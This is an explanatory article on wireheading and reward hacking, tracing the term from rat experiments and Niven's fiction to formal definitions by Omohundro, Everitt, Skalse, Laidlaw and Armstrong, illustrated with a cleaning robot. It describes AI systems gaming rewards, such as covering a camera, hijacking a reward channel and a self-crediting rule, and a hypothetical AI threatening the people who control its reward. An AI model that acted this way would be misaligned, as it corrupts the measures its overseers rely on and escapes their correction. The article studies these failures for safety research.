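# Wireheading in the broad sense: gaining reward by unintended behaviour

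## What does wireheading mean, and how did the word come to cover so much?

Wireheading originally meant stimulating the brain's reward system directly, usually with an electric current through a wire in the brain. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the word for machines that obtain a high score without doing the work the score should reflect, and some extended it to students, forgers and whole societies. In its broadest use, it covers any case in which an agent gains reward through behaviour the reward was not meant to encourage. The original meaning covers a rat that presses a lever to send current into its own brain, and the broadest also covers a program that gains points through a bug in a game and a student who copies a classmate's homework.

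### Agents, rewards and proxies

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person crossing town or a dog begging at the table. Everitt (2018) similarly defines an AI program as a computer program that automatically finds ways to achieve goals. A chess program, for example, finds its moves by comparing strategies rather than by following moves its programmer wrote down. This makes such programs useful, but it also means they can find strategies nobody had in mind.

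In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Training a dog with biscuits works on the same principle. Suppose an owner wants a dog to leave visitors alone, and gives it a biscuit whenever it stops jumping up at them and sits. The reward function is the rule or process that turns what happened into a reward, in this case one biscuit for each sit. The policy is how the agent chooses its actions in each situation, such as the dog's habit of sitting when the owner's hand goes to a pocket. The intended goal is what the reward was meant to encourage, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here, the goal is for the dog to leave visitors alone. Sitting is only a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. The dog may learn that it gets more biscuits by jumping up and then sitting than by never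 jumping at all.

People rely on proxies because they often cannot observe the thing they care about. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* calls the design of rewards that lead to good policies "reward engineering", and says it is particularly hard for things that nobody can observe, such as socioeconomic status. Schools cannot directly observe how well pupils understand a subject either, so they use test scores.

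Test scores are also the stock example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Braganza points out in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that when scores become the target, teachers may start "teaching to the test", and the link between the scores and what they were supposed to measure breaks down. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, but Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem first and Goodhart with noticing it independently. Campbell's version, as reproduced in *Every attempt to manage academia makes it worse*, is that heavy use of a social indicator in decisions corrupts the indicator and also distorts the social process it was meant to monitor. Both laws describe what happens to a measure,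 whereas wireheading refers to what the agent does.

### From rats to fiction to machines

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever to send current into their own brains, and the rats pressed it again and again. (That they regularly did so until they starved is a story that many later writers repeat as fact and that The Next Web (2021) calls a rumour.)

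The word came later, from the science fiction writer Larry Niven. *Galaxy Science Fiction* published his detective novella "The Organleggers" in January 1969, and it was later retitled "Death by Ecstasy" (SFF Remembrance, *Novella Review*, 2025). A wirehead in Niven's stories is a person with an implant, the "droud", that feeds current to the pleasure centre of the brain. In his imagined future, no habit is more addictive, and wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs. Niven explained the invention to his readers by referring to the rats. He also imagined the "tasp", a device that stimulates someone else's pleasure centre from a distance, without surgery and, if necessary, without consent. Other novelists used the word differently. In Bruce Sterling's Shaper/Mechanist stories, it refers to people who link their minds to computers, a sense unrelated to reward.

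Writers on AI kept Niven's meaning but applied the word to machines. In *The Wirehead Problem*, a talk about machine intelligence, Tyler uses it for agents that have short-circuited their reward systems and so get pleasurable sensations without performing useful tasks. His first two examples are still the drug addict and the rodent with electrodes in its head.

Nobody could show, though, that machines felt pleasure. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who surveyed the subject in 2014, remarked that he knew of no way to make a computer feel pleasure or pain in the human sense. But machines can share the structure of wireheading, in which an internal signal that represents success is driven by something other than the events that normally drive it. In the biological version, Tomasik writes, electrical impulses and chemical molecules carry an organism's reward signals, and drugs or electrodes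 can in principle fake both. AISafety.info, a website that introduces the field to newcomers, illustrates the general case with a counter in the agent's head that determines how satisfied the agent is. The agent is wireheaded if something pushes the counter up while the agent's goals remain unachieved. An AI might do this to itself by gaining access to its reward function and setting its reward to the maximum.

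### Omohundro on counterfeit utility

In the uses described so far, wireheading still requires something to act directly on a signal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro provided the material for a much wider use in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design would share certain tendencies. He framed the argument in terms of utility, the economist's term for a number that expresses how desirable an outcome is, and utility functions, which assign those numbers. According to the abstract, almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification "and their utility measurement systems from corruption". Changing a system's utility function changes what it pursues, while corrupting its measurement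 leaves its goal the same but makes it wrong about whether it is achieving that goal.

*Wireheading*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki for people who work on AI safety, quotes Omohundro on the second danger: "An important class of vulnerabilities arises when the subsystems for measuring utility become corrupted." His first example is people, for whom he suggested that pleasure is what an assessment of high utility feels like. Because neurochemicals carry this signal, anyone who can manipulate them can manipulate the assessment. People may think they want pleasure when it is really a signal of what they want. Someone who sits in a corner smoking crack has subverted the measuring system and is worse off by the standard it was meant to apply.

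In the full text, which Omohundro (2024) also published in Polish, he then argued that every human system for measuring and rewarding desirable behaviour is open to similar corruption. Money serves as utility in a market society, so people forge it, and he compared the pressure to forge with the pressure to make synthetic drugs. Society responds with precious metals, intricate printing, cryptography and a Secret Service, and forgers counter each advance with new techniques. Schools measure learning by grades, so students copy answers, find out the questions beforehand or alter their marks on the school's computers. In online shops, authors solicit good reviews of their own books, and readers learn to ignore reviewers who have written only a few, which creates an incentive to bribe reviewers with solid reputations.

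One of Omohundro's cases was Eurisko, an AI system that Douglas Lenat developed in the 1970s. Eurisko rated its own rules by how often they had contributed to good results. A rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them. It earned a very high rating because it appeared to have contributed to everything that went well. Omohundro added that corporations are vulnerable to the same kind of parasite.

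Omohundro used "counterfeit utility" for all of these cases, meaning satisfaction or a score without the good it is supposed to indicate. He used "wirehead" more narrowly, for the rats and for people who might end up like them. He treated a machine that raises its own counter as analogous to them, and forged money and bribed reviewers as parallel cases of corrupted measurement.

Omohundro's chess machine makes the narrower idea precise. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of his conference presentation, describes a robot with an internal register of the games it has won. If its utility function is to make the register as large as possible, a subprogram may work out that "we can just increment this register" and skip the chess. He argued that the problem goes away if the utility function refers to what the designers want to happen in the world. According to the paper, a machine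 that correctly represents "playing chess" and "winning" will use its model of the world to predict that a version of itself that spends its time raising the counter would win fewer games, and so will reject the change. If the machine had instead evolved without access to its own workings, its utility function might have come to be the counter itself. Once given access, that machine would conclude that playing chess is a waste of effort. Omohundro used this to explain why humans are vulnerable to wireheading.

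The argument depends heavily on the word "correctly". A designer has to specify "winning", or something far vaguer, as a goal in a form that refers to the world. Although many people expected capable self-improving systems to avoid wireheading, Yampolskiy's survey still counted it as an unsolved problem in such systems.

### Loosening the definition

The same survey, Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, treated Omohundro's parallels to wireheading as instances of it. Yampolskiy began with the rats and with drugs, then proposed to "loosen our definition of wireheading to include other forms of direct reward generation". The looser definition covered counterfeit money, academic cheating and several other human practices, most of them from Omohundro's list. In all these cases, he wrote, the participants go directly for the reward without doing anything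 productive, and society gets nothing for it.

The added examples also change what the word means. Yampolskiy's general definition, later in the same introduction, is triggering the reward system directly instead of performing actions that affect the environment and are associated with particular rewards. The rat fits this definition, but the student who copies homework does not, because a teacher still reads the work, believes it, and awards the mark in the ordinary way. Only the learning is missing. A forger, too, has to get a shopkeeper to accept the banknote. "Directly" originally described how the reward reaches the agent, but in the looser definition it describes what the agent left out, such as the learning. The Next Web makes the same shift when it compares Olds's rats to a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners and piled up points without finishing the race. The program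 did not tamper with its score, and it earned every point under the rules as written.

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry first defines wireheading as artificial stimulation of the brain. It then gives a "more expanded sense", which covers any method that produces counterfeit utility "by directly maximizing a good feeling" while failing to realise "what we value". Its examples are cocaine, heroin, cigarettes and gambling. This expanded sense is still narrower than Yampolskiy's, because it requires a good feeling, and neither Eurisko's parasite rule nor the boat program is known to have had one. It is also harder to apply than the original sense, because an observer can use anatomy to tell whether an electrode is stimulating a brain, but needs a view of what is valuable, and of who "we" are, to tell whether a pleasure fails to realise "what we value".

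Many more human behaviours qualify as wireheading if evolution counts as the designer. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* treats pleasure as a reward function that evolution created to make people eat, survive, have sex and climb in status. It counts art, protected sex and partying among civilisation's new ways of stimulating that function, though few people who enjoy a concert would accept that they are doing what the rat did.

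In another use of the word, the wirehead and the agent seeking success are different parties. AISafety.info notes that some thought experiments about a powerful AI with the goal "make humans happy" end with the AI pumping people full of heroin. The people are wireheads in nearly Niven's sense, and the AI has a kind of tasp. The AI's own reward mechanism is intact, but it has met its stated goal in a way its designers did not want, so on the broadest definition it is wireheading too.

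People have argued over the word for more than a decade. GreaterWrong's *Wireheading*, a copy of the same wiki entry, lists posts under the term including "A definition of wireheading" (2012), "Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder" (2019), "Clarifying wireheading terminology" (2022), and a December 2025 paper on whether language models that evaluate themselves will wirehead.

### The broad sense and the narrow sense

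Two definitions cover most of the ground:

- Wireheading in the narrow sense is gaining reward by taking control of the reward signal or of what measures success.
- Wireheading in the broad sense is gaining reward by behaviour that the reward was not meant to encourage.

From here on, "wireheading" by itself means the broad sense, and the narrow sense always appears with its adjective. Machine learning researchers usually call the broad phenomenon reward hacking, although some use that term more strictly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a 2020 conference paper, describes reward hacking as optimisation that exploits loopholes in the specification of a reward function, which fits the boat program better than the rat. The rat is closer to reward tampering, which AISafety.info gives as an overlapping term for when an agent interferes with its own reward.

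The definition determines whether the rat, the program and the student are examples of one thing. In the narrow sense, the rat is a clear case, but the program is not, because it left the scoring alone. A student who copies homework is not a clear case either, but one who breaks into the school's computer and changes the mark is. In the broad sense, all of them count. The broad sense is more useful for judging whether a high score is evidence of the thing it stands for, because in each case the score is high and the thing is absent. It is less useful for preventing the behaviour, because keeping the agent away from the lever or the school's computer does not fix a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing.

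## How can "reward gained by unintended behaviour" be defined exactly?

Read literally, the broad definition covers too much, including behaviour that is unintended only because nobody thought of it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, it surprised human experts with a move now known as Move 37. AlphaGo's programmers had not intended that move, but nobody would call it wireheading, because it helped the program win, as they had intended.

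*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares AlphaGo's Move 37 with an experiment with Lego. The experimenters wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. Nobody expected either method, but only AlphaGo's brought about the result its designers wanted. The definition therefore has to require an unintended outcome, not just an unintended method. An agent wireheads in the broad sense when it gains reward without bringing about the outcome the reward was meant to produce.

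"Outcome" has to include how a task is done as well as the final state of the world. If an owner wants the kitchen cleaned without waking the baby, a noisy robot misses the intended goal even if it leaves the kitchen spotless. Whether a solution counts as unintended also depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards may count the flipped block as a success. They place such solutions on a spectrum from desirable to undesirable and say they have no objective way to tell them apart. A formal definition can only show exactly where someone has to make that judgement.

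### A robot with ten steps

Suppose a robot has 10 steps to deal with a dirty floor. It gets 1 point for each step left once its camera detects no dirt. Its owner wants a clean floor, so the true reward is 1 point for each step left once the floor is clean.

| What the robot does | Steps used | Observed reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Pushes the dirt out of view | 2 | 8 | 0 |
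| Covers the camera | 1 | 9 | 0 |

A robot that learns from the observed reward and tries all three often enough will end up covering its camera. If it found a way to blow the dirt into the bin with its own exhaust in 3 steps, it would earn 7 points of both observed and true reward. This might astonish the owner, but it would be a legitimate solution, like AlphaGo's Move 37.

Subtracting true reward from observed reward gives a gap of 0 for cleaning, 8 for pushing and 9 for covering. This gap is not enough for a definition, because it could arise by chance or from a fault that the robot did not cause. The subtraction also only makes sense if both rewards use the same scale.

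### A gap between reality and the agent's model

In 2012, Anja Heinisch proposed that an agent is wireheaded if it systematically exploits a gap between its true utility, calculated on reality, and its substitute utility, calculated on its model of reality. Agents need substitutes because evaluating everything they care about would take too much computation. Heinisch added that an agent wireheads itself if it deliberately creates such gaps or searches for them.

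The robot's gap can come from its model or from its substitute utility. If the robot mistakes the camera image for the floor, pushing the dirt behind the sofa leaves it with a false model in which the floor is clean. A more capable robot might remember where the dirt went. Its model would then be accurate, but its substitute utility would still count steps without visible dirt, so it would still get 8 points for a floor worth 0. The definition covers both robots and both versions of the camera trick.

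The word "systematically" excludes luck. If a draught blows a cloth over the lens one afternoon, the robot scores 9 and the floor stays dirty, but the robot has not exploited anything. If it then starts to park under the curtain every day, it is exploiting the reward. A robot with a permanent blind spot in its camera is an intermediate case. It cleans everything it can see and regularly scores too high, so the gap between its score and the floor's cleanliness is systematic, but it is unclear whether the robot exploits that gap.

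Heinisch's definition also refers to the agent's own true utility. That works fairly well for a person, who may regret an evening's drinking by her own standards. But unless someone builds the owner's wishes into the robot, its only utility is the points, and by that measure covering the camera is the best thing to do. To apply the definition to the robot, one has to replace "its true utility" with "its owner's true utility".

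Another difficulty is that many learning systems have no explicit model of reality on which to calculate anything. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) distinguish model-based agents, which plan with an explicit model of their environment, from model-free agents, which only learn how much reward to expect from each action. They add that the distinction is blurred in theory, because a model-free agent may build a model implicitly. A model-free robot that has learned to cover its camera may have no representation of the floor, true or false.

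For agents that do plan with a model, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a mathematical counterpart to part of Heinisch's idea. A model is exploitable if one policy is worth more than another in the model but less in reality. For example, the robot might plan in a simulator where anything behind the sofa ceases to exist. Pushing is worth 8 in the simulator and cleaning is worth 6, but their real values are 0 and 6. The paper proves that if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, every model in which the ranking of policies differs from the real one is exploitable, unless all policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

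Many of these reversals may be tiny, and their possible size depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The model's error is the largest difference between its probabilities for what happens next and the true ones. The paper's rule of thumb is that, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the largest reversal is at most about 100 times this error for an effective horizon of 10 steps, and about 10,000 times for 100 steps. A robot that is at most 1% wrong about each step could misjudge a pair of 10-step plans by about a point in each direction. The result does not apply to the robot that remembers where the dirt went, because its model agrees with reality and its only fault is that it gets points for the wrong thing.

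### Reward that passes through a corruption function

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the gap in the environment instead of the agent's head. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each state. They then split the reward in two and added a corruption function C, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the agent observes:

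observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

C leaves the true reward unchanged when nothing is wrong. For the robot, the true and observed rewards are both 0 per step when the floor is visibly dirty and both 1 when it is clean. When the dirt is behind the sofa, or the lens is covered and the floor is dirty, the true reward is 0 but C changes it to 1. Adding up the 10 steps gives the totals in the table.

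This model was meant to describe several kinds of failure in the same terms. Everitt and colleagues applied it to the boat that circled for points, to a hypothetical house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor, and to an agent that hijacks its reward channel. They called only the last case wireheading. All three count as corruption, whether the agent interfered with anything or merely benefited from a badly written rule, though that difference matters for the narrow sense of wireheading.

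They measured the damage as regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best agent that knows the environment. If the robot's only options are the three in the table, cleaning has a regret of 0 and each trick has a regret of 6.

Their "no free lunch" theorem shows how little an agent can learn from observed reward alone. If the true reward could be any function of the state, and the corruption could be any function too, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward is reversed (1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1) and the corruption changes so that the observed reward stays the same.

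In the robot's mirror world, the house might belong to an artist who has scattered sawdust on the floor for an exhibition and wants it to stay there. Each step with sawdust is truly worth 1, and each step with a clean floor is worth 0. The robot observes the same rewards as before because the corruption affects different states in this house.

| What the robot does | Observed reward in both houses | True reward, ordinary owner | True reward, artist |
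|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans the floor | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Pushes the dirt out of view | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Covers the camera | 9 | 0 | 10 |

A robot that always cleans loses nothing in the ordinary house and 6 points at the artist's. For a robot that always covers its camera, these losses are reversed. The robot's best strategy against both possibilities is to toss a coin between cleaning and covering, which loses an average of 3 points in either house. That is half of 6, exactly the theorem's limit. No amount of experience helps, because the robot can't observe anything that distinguishes the houses.

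The theorem assumes that every reward function and every corruption function is possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because this assumption removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. Designers do know something about that connection, for example that few of their customers are sawdust artists and that a covered lens gives poor evidence about a floor. The theorem shows that this knowledge must come from a source other than the reward.

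Some knowledge about the corruption may still not be enough. In a further theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers guarantee certain states are free of corruption and limit the number of corrupt states among the rest. They also assume that the agent can move freely and stay wherever it likes, and that states with high true reward are common. They compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward, which it tries to maximise. In some environments that meet these conditions, both agents do almost as badly as possible in the long run. With 100 states outside the guaranteed set, two corrupt states are enough to cause an average loss of 0.99 out of a possible 1 point per step. An agent that cannot find out which states are corrupt will settle on whichever looks best, and that may be a corrupt one.

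The model is incomplete as a definition of wireheading because it describes an environment in which reward can mislead, whatever the agent does there. An agent that wants the true reward can end up by mistake in the same state as one that only pursues points, and the corruption function has the same value for both. Corruption also includes cases where intended behaviour goes unrewarded. If a stain on the lens looks like dirt, a robot that cleans the floor under that stain earns a true reward of 6 but an observed reward of 0.

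### When the proxy and the goal rank behaviour differently

To calculate a loss from corruption, one needs numbers for the true reward. Often a designer can only say which of two results is better. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, therefore built their definition on rankings. Write J_proxy(π) for the total proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and J_true(π) for its true reward. The pair of reward functions is hackable, relative to a set of available policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

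J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The robot's proxy is hackable because changing from cleaning to pushing raises the observed reward from 6 to 8 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 0. Changing from pushing to covering does not meet this condition, because the observed reward rises from 8 to 9 but the true reward is already 0 and cannot fall.

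A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, no change in which rooms are cleaned raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. If it rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 even though the owner values that at 2. Rounding carries a similar risk. Giving 1 for every room is safe if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom would then score 2 for work worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen would score 1 for work worth 3.

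Skalse and colleagues prove that no interesting safe simplifications exist once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, including policies that act partly at random. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. The result also holds if the agent is restricted to policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward, or to policies that are almost free of randomness.

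A lottery shows why randomness matters. Suppose the owner improves the robot's reward so that cleaning earns 6, pushing 3 and covering 0. The true rewards are still 6, 0 and 0. Among these three behaviours the proxy is safe, because it never puts a worse one above a better one. Now let the robot draw lots at the start, with a 40% chance of cleaning and a 60% chance of covering its camera. It earns 2.4 points on average by either measure. Always pushing earns 3 by the proxy and 0 in truth, so the proxy puts pushing above the lottery and the true reward puts it below. (Remembering the result of a draw takes a policy that depends on the past. The theorem also covers policies that choose afresh in each state, for which the proof is harder.)

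The general reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each combination of state and action counts in proportion to how often the policy reaches it. If the sums for two reward functions are increased by different changes of policy, some small change will increase one sum and decrease the other. The only way to rule this out is for the same changes to increase both sums, whatever the starting policy, and then the two reward functions rank all policies alike.

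With a finite list of policies, by contrast, a safe and informative proxy does exist. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually altering the true reward until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. The resulting proxy differs from the true reward but reverses no ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a minor correction to the theorem that leaves its main conclusion intact. It adds the condition that the frequencies with which the policies visit states and actions must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward reverses some pair, unless one of the two rewards ranks them all equally.

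Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They also call their definition arguably too strict. Because it is symmetric, a proxy counts as hackable even if the only reversal involves some elaborate behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would be hackable because it gives no reward for solving climate change, even though the robot would not discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes.

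The definition is too lenient when every available policy has the same true reward. Suppose the robot's brush is broken, so it can only sit still, push dirt around or cover its camera. Every policy then has a true reward of 0. Since no change of policy can lower the true reward, the proxy counts as unhackable under the definition, even though the robot covers its camera and gets 9 points while the floor stays dirty.

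### Worse than what?

Hackability compares any two policies, however odd, and sets no level of true reward below which something has gone wrong. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argued that a definition needs such a level and must also specify which rewards count as reasonable proxies. If the robot were rewarded for making the floor dirtier, its reward would rise as the true reward fell, but nobody would call that hacking, because dirtiness was never a plausible proxy for cleanliness.

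They solve both problems with a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy runs into. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

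For the robot, the base policy could imitate a human cleaner, taking 5 steps and earning 5 points in both proxy and true reward. Under this policy, the camera sees no dirt exactly when the floor is clean, so the proxy looks perfect. The optimised robot covers its camera and earns a true reward of 0, less than the base policy's 5, so the definition correctly counts this as hacking. The definition also explains why a sensible person might have chosen this proxy, since the correlation fails only when the robot does things no cleaner does.

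However, whether a policy counts as hacking depends heavily on the base policy. Suppose the base policy is a slow robot that takes 9 steps and earns 1 point. Another robot first covers its camera and then cleans the floor anyway, for an observed reward of 9 and a true reward of 5. It does better than the base policy, so it does not count as hacking, even though 4 of its 9 points came from covering the camera.

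Earning reward by unintended behaviour is also not necessarily harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theoretical work often compares agents with the best possible performance and so cannot separate disappointing results from damaging ones. Their baseline is the value the world would have had if nobody had deployed an agent. Without a robot, the dirt would have stayed on the floor and the true reward would have been 0. A robot that covers its camera also earns a true reward of 0, so it is useless but harmless. A robot that pushed the dirt into an air duct that carried it to the bedrooms would fall below the baseline.

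### Accident and incompetence

A low true reward can also be the result of plain incompetence. If the robot drives in circles for 10 steps, both its observed and true rewards are 0, and it has not gained anything by unintended behaviour. Everitt and Hutter separate this kind of failure from misalignment with an inequality:

true value ≥ success by the agent's own measure − misalignment

Misalignment here is the average absolute difference between the values that the agent's and the designer's utility functions assign to what happens. (The definition first rescales the two functions to make them comparable, which the robot's points do not need.) Driving in circles gives 0 ≥ 0 − 0, so the problem is that the robot does not succeed. Covering the camera gives 0 ≥ 9 − 9, so the robot succeeds completely but the misalignment cancels out its success. The inequality only sets a minimum, because an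 agent that scores badly on a poor measure may still do something useful, as the robot with the stained lens does.

Cases are harder when what looks like a mistake earns reward. Suppose the robot sets out to clean but is so clumsy that in 4 steps it sweeps all the dirt under the sofa. It gets 6 points, the same as for a clean floor. The corrupted-reward model counts the resulting state as corrupt, however the robot reached it. Hackability is a property of the two reward functions and the available policies, so it does not depend on what the robot did or why. Only Heinisch's definition depends on whether the agent exploits the gap, and this robot does not, at least the first time.

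Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent is incompetent or has different preferences. Everitt and Hutter discuss agents that fail to protect their own utility functions from changes. Such an agent may be incompetent, because it neglects something it needs to succeed by its own measure, or its behaviour may show that it is indifferent to the change. They note that decision theorists have long known that several sets of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices equally well. Likewise, a robot that keeps backing into a curtain until the cloth covers its lens could be driving poorly, or it could be skilfully collecting points.

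In reinforcement learning, these cases can be told apart without considering what the robot wants. The owner can stop giving points while the lens is dark and let the training continue. If the robot then stops backing into the curtain, the points were sustaining the habit, and if it carries on, it probably just drives badly. By the same test, sweeping dirt under the sofa can begin as an accident and become wireheading, because each reward of 6 points makes the robot more likely to do it again. "Systematically exploits" can then mean that the agent keeps doing something because it brings reward, although it does not bring about the outcome that the reward was for. This reading excludes a single windfall and a failure that earns no reward, but includes the robot with the broken brush.

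### What "true reward" presupposes

All these versions need a true reward, but none explains how to find it. Marklund and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer has preferences over everything that could happen and, with enough time, could in principle write them down as a program. Under these assumptions, the true reward is a fact about the designer, and any uncertainty about the preferences exists only because the designer has not yet done that work.

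Everitt and Hutter are less optimistic. They say that designers do not fully know their own preferences, and that philosophers have not agreed on what people want or should want. Designers may also fail to program even the preferences they do know correctly, because of bugs and limits on time and computing power. If they are right, the table assigns the robot's owner more precise preferences than she has. She may never have considered whether a clean floor with a scratch in it is worth 6 points, or whether dirt behind a sofa that nobody ever moves is worth 0. If she has no view until someone asks her, then before that there is no fact about whether the robot gained its points the wrong way. A definition that refers to "the designer" also cannot settle who should set the true reward when several people disagree, or when the agent is an animal that nobody designed.

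Skalse and colleagues and Everitt and colleagues both assume that the true reward is a number attached to each situation and added up over time. But Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 result by David Abel and others that such rewards cannot express every possible ranking of policies. For example, someone who wants the robot to clean either every room or none, in fairness to all the flatmates, may have a clear preference but no simple way to write it as points per room.

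In experiments, researchers avoid these problems by choosing the true reward themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, simulated a road on which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of the total time all vehicles spent commuting. This makes hacking easy to measure, because the simulator calculates both. But the "true" reward is still a formula, which the researchers trust more than the proxy. A city that cared about noise or pedestrians would have reason to call commuting time a proxy too.

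## Which cases are wireheading on every definition, and which only on the broad one?

Writers who define wireheading more narrowly disagree about what counts, and the easiest way to compare their definitions is to apply them all to the same cases.

### An AI that has to raise the air pressure

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, built his definition from examples that people readily recognise. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), he imagined an AI that controls the weather and receives a reward for raising air pressure. It could earn this reward in several unwelcome ways:

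1. It rewrites its internal reward counter.
2. It alters the wire that feeds the counter.
3. It threatens the people who decide what goes down the wire.
4. It seizes all the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure.
5. It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
6. It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide.

Armstrong counted everything on this list as wireheading except the carbon dioxide. The cases range from the AI's own memory to the wire, the judges, the instruments and the air around them, but in each one the AI manipulates something much smaller than the thing it was supposed to change. For example, a barometer and a panel of judges are both tiny compared with the atmosphere.

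Armstrong's definition starts from a goal, which may be unwritten. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that was meant to measure the goal and no longer does so afterwards. This makes the narrow sense of the word more exact. Armstrong noted that many papers, including some of his own, describe one set-up and define a particular violation of it as wireheading. He thought such definitions were correct for their set-ups but missed cases outside them. His definition is mainly new in that nobody has to specify the channel in advance, because one can look at the situation and check whether anything in it works as a narrow channel.

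The carbon dioxide fails this test because it raises the pressure of the whole atmosphere, which is the scale on which the AI was meant to work, and the barometers measure the rise accurately. The AI has still failed, since whoever wanted higher pressure presumably wanted something like better weather for people to enjoy, and the air is now dangerous to breathe. This is wireheading in the broad sense. For Armstrong, it is a failure to give the AI the right goal, and only some such failures are wireheading.

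He therefore rejected Heinisch's definition as too general. It is based on the gap between an agent's true utility and the substitute it calculates, so the carbon dioxide example fits if the AI's model of the air leaves out which gases the air contains. He thought the definition came close to counting every instance of Goodhart's law as wireheading. In his view, every case of wireheading is an instance of Goodhart's law, because the agent maximises a proxy, but many instances of the law involve no takeover of a measurement.

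Armstrong gives the example of teaching to the test, which he did not count as wireheading in typical schools. Teachers who drill pupils in particular skills and make them memorise facts are doing what teachers do anyway, even if they choose the facts with the test in mind. He would say that the school had gained control of the measurement only in extreme cases. Copying homework does seem to count as wireheading under his definition, even though the student never alters the mark directly. Homework is a narrow channel for finding out what the student has learned, and copying makes it useless for that purpose while teaching the student nothing.

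Armstrong considered the boat that circled for points in CoastRunners an interesting edge case that probably did not qualify as wireheading. In the game's very small world, the program was supposed to go round and hit targets, and it found an unusual way to do so. He would more readily have called the same behaviour wireheading in a richer game such as SimCity, where the player builds a city while balancing taxes, population and amenities. The score there is meant to reflect all of these, so an agent that scored by going round in circles would have found something much narrower than the intended goal.

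The boat could thus make the same movements and earn the same points in both games, yet only one case would look like wireheading. Armstrong accepted that this leaves much to judgement. The cleaning robot from the ten-step example wireheads on his definition if it covers its camera, but pushing the dirt behind the sofa is harder to classify, because the robot leaves the camera alone and moves all the dirt it was meant to remove.

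### Domes of every size

Armstrong used the domes to argue that no definition of this kind can be perfectly sharp. A dome just big enough for one barometer is clearly wireheading, but a single dome around the whole planet, with extra air pumped in, is clearly not, because it raises the pressure of all the air people breathe. If the small domes grow until they merge and enclose the planet, the first case gradually turns into the second, so some of the domes in between must be ambiguous.

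A commenter on the post denied that this was a paradox of the heap, the puzzle of how many grains one can remove from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. An agent does whatever earns the most reward, and a small change in the reward can abruptly change which behaviour is best. Small domes are best if the reward depends on the barometers' readings, but one huge dome is best if it depends on the pressure of the whole atmosphere. The commenter saw no reasonably simple reward in between that would make medium-sized domes best.

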